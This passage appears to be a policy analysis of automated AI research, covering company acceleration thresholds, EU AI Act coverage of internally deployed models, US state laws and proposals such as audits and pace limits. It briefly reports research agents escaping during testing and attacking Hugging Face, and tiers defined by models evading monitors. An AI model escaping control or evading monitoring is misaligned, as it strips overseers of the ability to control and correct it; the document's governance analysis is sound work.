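| Anthropic, acceleration | AI capabilities improve at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation | The same as for replacement |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Strengthen security and review the safety of large-scale internal use |
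| Google DeepMind, automation | A model that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same, with stronger security |

Anthropic's acceleration threshold, double the normal rate of progress, is harder to meet than it may sound. In Anthropic's example, compute and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate would mean two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If compute only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient that year, which would normally take three years. Doubling staff productivity would not be enough, since research also depends on compute.

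### Which thresholds the latest models have reached

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol falls below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI released both models on 17 November, so under its own policy it must have judged Astra's safeguards sufficient.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on tests for the Critical level in biology and cybersecurity, but its self-improvement section covers only tests for High. OpenAI may intend to recognise the Critical level from the pace of its research instead, but it would have to wait several months to confirm that the acceleration had lasted.

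In 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but it was less confident about this than for any earlier model. It relied mainly on its staff's experience of using the model in their daily work, and acknowledged that outsiders would find the basis for such a judgement hard to follow. Later that year it reached the same conclusion about Opus 5, which it found was "not close" to replacing its researchers and engineers.

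On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the acceleration threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, in which Anthropic concluded that the model had probably not met it. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, whereas the prospectus is based on the company's overall progress and what it expects from future models. Anthropic's policy allows this, because the threshold applies when the company observes or expects a doubling.

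Counting expected progress is sensible, because by the time a benchmark shows an acceleration, the research behind it is already over. But it makes the decision hard to check. Anthropic didn't state in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. METR saw forecasts for future models but couldn't share them because of Anthropic's redactions.

The announcement triggers the plans in the table, including "eyes on everything", a programme to record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour. It doesn't commit Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic has also promised to delay development if it has a clear lead and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. That would be hard to show while its rivals are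 so close.

Outside review is the most concrete consequence. Once its models cross the threshold, Anthropic must show at least one independent reviewer a nearly complete version of any risk report whose public version omits important information. The reviewer can then publish its disagreements with Anthropic and its opinion of the redactions.

### Whether anyone can measure these thresholds

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, only 1.5 per cent below the threshold of two. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from roughly 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to establish whether the true value is above or below the threshold.

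METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. Anthropic's filing four days later only partly supports Cotra's conclusion, because Anthropic based its decision on expected progress rather than on observations of current models.

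Part of the problem is the choice of baseline. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress made without significant help from AI. AP (2026) summarised METR's finding as development about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic's engineers were already using AI then. As automation spreads, the period without significant AI help becomes older and harder to compare with the present. Anthropic also admitted in a November filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

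OpenAI's High level has a similar weakness. To measure it directly, OpenAI would have to compare its researchers' productivity with what it would be with only 2024 tools and with a capable human assistant. It could do this for a few tasks, but probably not for all its research, so in practice it has to use test scores instead. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, acknowledges that some tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but that a good score doesn't establish that it has.

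The Code doesn't define "measurable". All of these thresholds qualify if the word means only that evidence can support or weaken a judgement. But if two competent evaluators should usually reach the same answer, the acceleration thresholds don't qualify, at least when the true value is near the limit. The acceleration thresholds also describe the pace of a company's research, while under the Code, tiers should be based primarily on what a model can do. A company could use pace as an additional measure, but it would still need to test the model.

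Tiers like Alder's would be easier to measure, because evaluators can count completed projects and planted faults that reviewers miss. But a model could fall just short on both and still speed up research dramatically if the company runs a million copies of it. A good Framework would therefore combine tests of the model with limits on how the company uses it.

*Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Jackson at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US nonprofit, examines how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The companies' thresholds mostly depend on how capable a model is or how fast research is moving. A threshold based on configuration could apply sooner, for example when a company lets agents change training code without human approval. It would also be easier to verify,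 because a permission either exists or it doesn't. But it would need a capability test as well, or it would apply to weak models that pose little danger.

### How the companies' frameworks compare with the Code

The Framework a company gives the AI Office may be separate from the company's own policy. Anthropic, for example, assesses its models under both its Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. METR's review of the August risk report therefore concerns Anthropic's own threshold and doesn't establish whether the company complies with the Code.

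OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows a more direct comparison because it publicly summarizes the company's Framework under the Code. It places self-improvement under loss of control, which has three tiers. A tier 1 model can reliably complete complex tasks but is not close to expert level. A tier 2 model is broadly equivalent to an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. A tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

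OpenAI therefore ties research ability to stealth. A model that was as good as an expert researcher but bad at hiding its actions would be too capable for tier 1 and wouldn't fully meet the description of tier 2. Such a model could still greatly accelerate research, or pass on faults that it made no attempt to hide. The summary doesn't explain how OpenAI would decide which tier to put it in. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

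The clearest apparent gap concerns a different risk, harmful manipulation. Because this is one of the four specified risks, the Code requires measurable tiers for it and an estimate of its probability and severity. OpenAI gave no such tiers in its May summary and described its approach as exploratory. It was estimating the other three specified risks but was still developing a way to assess this one. OpenAI argues that for many kinds of manipulation, monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. That may be true, but the Code lets a company use other criteria in place of tiers only for risks outside the four.

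OpenAI may have added tiers since May, or its full document may have more detail. The AI Office can check, because signatories have to give it their complete, unredacted Frameworks.

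## Models used only inside the company: gaps in the law and proposals to close them

An AI company can use a new model in its own research for months before releasing it, and may never release it. Many legal duties begin only when a company puts a model on the market, so for automated research they can start too late or not at all. EU law probably covers much of this internal use, but no court has confirmed this. California and New York laws cover it explicitly, but regulators there mostly see summaries that the companies write.

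OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. By early 2026, METR estimated the average gap between the best internal and public models at about two months. Some models are never released, and a law that applied only after release would never have covered the research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces the problem to product safety law, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it and that harm comes from customers' use. But an internal research agent does useful work while helping to develop its successor. Because it has no customers to complain about it and no outside researchers to test it, regulators may not know it exists.

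### Whether the AI Act covers internal use

The AI Act treats models and systems differently. A system is a model combined with other components, such as tools and an interface, so a research agent is a system. The duties on systemic risk fall on companies that provide general-purpose models.

The argument that the Act doesn't cover models used only internally starts from Article 2(1)(a), which applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the market. The article also covers companies that put AI systems "into service", which includes supplying them for the company's own use, but it doesn't extend this to models. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If this reading is right, a company could run a million research agents and have no duties under the Act for the underlying model until it released the model.

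The best argument that the Act covers internal models comes from Recital 97, part of its introductory text. If a company builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A model can't do much research without tools and permissions, so almost any company that uses one for research has built such a system. Pistillo finds this argument persuasive, and Kwon and Casper adopt it. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but exempt the most capable ones.

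But EU courts use recitals to interpret a law, and a recital cannot override the law's articles. Pistillo relies on this principle to discount a different recital, and a company could use it to discount Recital 97.

The European Commission takes a middle position, treating a model used internally as placed on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. Agents that write most of the code for a commercial model would seem to meet the first condition. A company could argue that they aren't essential because people could build the model more slowly without them, but that argument would be weak if losing the agents would hurt the company more than losing half its researchers. The company would have a better case for excluding an experimental model that contributed to no product.

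This interpretation comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has also sought information on the systemic risks of Claude Mythos while the model was still unreleased, according to Courthouse News, as relayed in Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU Commission Opens Formal AI Act Inquiry Into Anthropic's Unreleased Mythos Model*.

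Location is another difficulty, because a system has to enter service in the EU. A company probably meets this condition if it lets staff in Paris or Dublin use an internal agent, but it may not if it restricts the agent to American staff and data centres. Pistillo points out that the Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, which could include research results sent to a European office. But that rule concerns systems, so it might not trigger the systemic-risk duties, which apply to models. A company could therefore try to avoid those duties by denying its European researchers access to the agent.

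### The research exemptions

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo, like Kwon and Casper, concludes that this exemption doesn't cover work to speed up commercial model development, because the Act treats product-oriented research separately.

Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law to draw the boundary between scientific and product-oriented research. That law counts work as scientific research only if it is done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and it treats scaling up production as product-oriented. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would be scientific research, while using AI agents to make the company's chips run more efficiently would be product-oriented.

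Scale is a poor basis for the comparison, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and clearly scientific. Purpose can also change, because a new training method may begin as basic research and end up in the next commercial model. In EU data protection law, scientific research has a broader meaning that includes privately funded work and technological development. But even a broad definition wouldn't exempt a model that the company also uses for its products, because research has to be the model's only purpose.

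Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. Pistillo takes this to cover work on the model, such as training it, but not work the model does once staff use it. The attack on Hugging Face is a hard case, because OpenAI was still testing the agents when they escaped. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

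### When the AI Office would get a report

The Code of Practice covers signatories' own use of their models, but only if the Act already applies to those models. Signatories must manage risk "along the entire model lifecycle", and the Code defines "use" to include their own use. However, the Code ties the detailed Model Report to placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that the AI Office would mainly receive the general Framework and reports of serious incidents for a model that stays inside the company.

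That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the argument they take from Pistillo. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the Model Report should be due when the research agents start work.

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical company that built Alder-4, starts using the model for research in January and releases it in July. If internal use triggers the reporting duty, the AI Office should receive the report in January. If it doesn't, the report arrives in July, after Alder-4 agents have spent six months working on Alder-5. If Alder never releases Alder-4, the AI Office may never receive a separate report on it.

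A company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the Act's compute threshold, so the AI Office should at least learn that large models exist. However, the Commission describes this as a duty for models that a company intends to place on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that the company plans to use only internally.

### What the AI Office can enforce

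The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can demand access to frontier models. According to Mondaq, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. For models placed on the market before August 2025, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

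Later amendments did not delay this. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the Act in July, partly because technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The rules for those systems now begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type (McCann FitzGerald, *Keeping Pace with the AI Act*). Enforcement against general-purpose models began on schedule, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

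OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests from the office about the summer's attacks on outside organisations. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' reporting. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Both companies have signed the Code, so the AI Office can hold them to their commitments.

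In September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These powers suit products better than internal research, because a model used only inside a company has no customers to recall it from. It also isn't clear that the Commission could make a company in California stop using such a model there.

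A fine could reach the company more easily. If Anthropic's annual revenue were four times its second-quarter revenue, the maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion, less than Anthropic now spends on compute in two weeks. Kwon and Casper suggest the stronger penalty of restricting a company's releases until it shows that its internal use complies.

The AI Office also has to find out about a violation. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, who would struggle to follow internal research at several companies. Its new whistleblower tool may help more than additional model tests, because employees can report what agents do inside their companies.

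### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in late 2025. They explicitly require large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The table compares the two laws as Kwon and Casper described them in January 2026.

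| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| When a company must review its risk assessments | Before deploying a model or using it "extensively" inside the company | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Regular report on internal use | Confidential summary of risk assessments every quarter | The same |
| Who receives it | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
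| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks |
| Registration of developers | None | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model, with renewal every two years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | None |

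The quarterly summaries have an advantage over the EU's rules because they don't depend on a release or on a disputed definition of the market, but they provide less detail. Neither law requires companies to submit the underlying test data or gives regulators an independent way to check the summaries.

Both laws also leave "extensively" undefined. Alder might let 20 employees try a model, then 200, and then connect it to the training code. It isn't clear which of these steps marks the start of extensive use, so a company that wanted to delay its review could choose the last.

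Companies also define which changes to a model are large enough to require new disclosures. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it further every day and connecting it to more tools. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the company treated each change as minor, no new disclosure would be due. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the tasks the best models can handle become nearly 80 per cent longer in the three months between summaries.

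California's whistleblower rules let covered staff raise concerns anonymously and receive monthly updates on the company's investigation. But an engineer who notices that agents have too much access may not be covered. New York's registry shows the state which companies to ask, but not which models they run internally.

### What federal policy covers

The United States had no federal law with comparable duties when Kwon and Casper wrote. They examined a Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once a model left the company. Officials would also need to know a secret model existed before they could ask for it.

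In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). If a company used a model internally for six months before releasing it, as happened with GPT-4, the government would get access after five months at the earliest. A model that was never released would not trigger this access. By early November, the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether it addresses automated research in some other way.

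The government has also gone beyond voluntary cooperation. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. This system gives officials wide discretion over releases but no regular information about what happens before a release.

### Compulsory reporting

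Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard indicators of research automation to officials and outside auditors. Some indicators would show how likely an intelligence explosion is, such as how a company divides research spending among people, experiments and AI agents. Others would show whether one has begun, or how well people oversee the agents. Companies whose models are best at AI research would face the strictest requirements.

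This is probably the cheapest of the main proposals, at least for figures that companies already record. But regulators would need staff who could interpret them. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a day.

The main danger is that trade secrets leak, or that officials pass them to a favoured company. Confidential reporting makes leaks less likely, but it also makes it harder for the public to detect officials passing on secrets.

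Companies could also manipulate the figures, especially if high figures brought extra duties. If the law counted research as "led by AI" only when no person approved it, a company could have someone click "approve" on every experiment without reading the results. Spending figures would be easier to check, because auditors can compare them with payrolls and computing invoices. I would start with spending figures, even though they are a poor measure of oversight, and ask for the underlying records wherever a company reports a judgement.

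### Auditors inside companies

The reliability of a company's report depends on how much access its checkers have. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent evaluators to test models before internal deployment, or place auditors inside some companies. They cite US nuclear and banking regulators as precedents. Kwon and Casper note that nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins.

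Delay could be the largest drawback of requiring evaluations before internal deployment. If every deployment required a 20-day evaluation and a company updated its agents weekly, the agents would never be ready to use. The law would have to exempt small changes, and companies could then avoid evaluation by dividing a large change into small ones.

Kwon and Casper discuss two ways to decide when checks should begin. A functional rule would apply when staff rely on a model for important work or give it access to sensitive systems. This targets the risk well but depends on what the company reports. A mechanical rule could set a limit on total inference compute. For example, Alder's 5,000 agents would reach a limit of $10 million at customer prices in about a week if each used $300 a day. Regulators could verify this more easily, but the rule might cover a harmless customer-service project and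 miss a few agents with permission to change the training code. The limit would also have to fall as models became cheaper to run.

Auditors could misuse their position too. A government could use inspectors to gather trade secrets or put pressure on a company it disliked, while a private auditor might be lenient with a company that was paying it. Having the regulator choose the auditors would help with leniency but not with government misuse.

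On-site auditors can verify compliance more easily because they can compare a company's claims with its logs and talk to staff. They still need the right to publish unfavourable conclusions. METR saw confidential evidence at Anthropic in October, but the public couldn't check METR's judgement because Anthropic had redacted so much of the evidence.

### Conditions on scaling up

Governments could also require companies to meet conditions before expanding automated research. Chan, Winter and colleagues mention adequate monitoring, isolated computing environments and procedures to pause particular research workloads. For example, a company might have to show that its monitors catch most sabotage planted as a test before its agents could start training runs without approval.

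This would take up staff time and slow a company down somewhat, but it could continue other research in the meantime. A requirement to isolate agents is fairly easy to check, because an auditor can try to reach the internet from inside the environment. It is harder to check that monitoring works well, since a monitor that catches planted faults may miss new ones. Vague conditions would be the easiest to abuse. If officials could decide case by case what counted as "adequate", they could approve one company's research and hold up its rival's on the same evidence.

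### Limits on the pace of progress

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down, not an immediate pause. IFP finds some evidence for their claim that full automation is close, but notes that they don't justify their claims in detail or explain what pacing would involve.

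In IFP's version, officials would first set thresholds for the kinds of automated research likely to create severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff from that research to safety work or to spreading existing AI capabilities more widely. Progress under this proposal could still be much faster than it is today.

This is more practical than a general slowdown, but the incentives would have to be very strong. A company that expects to overtake its rivals by automating research won't stop for a small tax break. Moving chips to customers also wouldn't prevent an acceleration if the remaining agents find ways to do the same research with less compute.

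Most of IFP's 23 measures are preparations, such as better information about automated research, defences against cyber and biological attacks, and technology to verify agreements. IFP chose measures that should be useful even if the risks prove small, and that avoid creating a regulatory system likely to be misused. This makes them easier to support, but they would not by themselves stop a company from accelerating its AI research next year.

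On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested measure is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of seven means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The losses of 1.93 and 1.92 in the ZGCM team's attention trials correspond to perplexities of about 6.9 and 6.8.

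Perplexity is easy to measure and gives a precise number. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), objects that it misses much of what makes models capable, can be gamed easily and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is especially serious for automated research, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at experiments without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its agents became far more useful. Giving the agents better tools, or running ten times as many, wouldn't change the perplexity either. Kaplan still published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, so the proposal may lead to a better one.

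A direct limit on the pace of research would avoid some of these problems but would be hard to enforce. If the true pace were close to the limit, neither the company nor the regulator could prove whether it had been exceeded, as with Anthropic's own acceleration threshold. Setting the limit at the wrong level could also have serious consequences, since it would delay medical and other benefits if too strict and have no effect if too loose.

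Pace limits are also the most open to abuse. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. Companies could similarly agree among themselves on a limit that the leaders had already passed and smaller rivals had not. Publishing the criteria and letting companies challenge decisions in court would make both kinds of abuse harder, though a court case could easily outlast the model's useful life.

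An international agreement would need a way to check what other countries' data centres are doing. Their size and electricity use reveal where many of them are, but not whether they are running a research agent or a chatbot, since both use the same chips. IFP therefore wants government and industry to build test sites for verification technology, including a data centre designed to be fully verifiable. It also wants the United States to discuss guidelines with China while tightening controls on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy. IFP argues that a longer American lead would provide time and leverage. But that lead might also convince China that a pace limit was meant to keep it behind, and make it less willing to let inspectors in.
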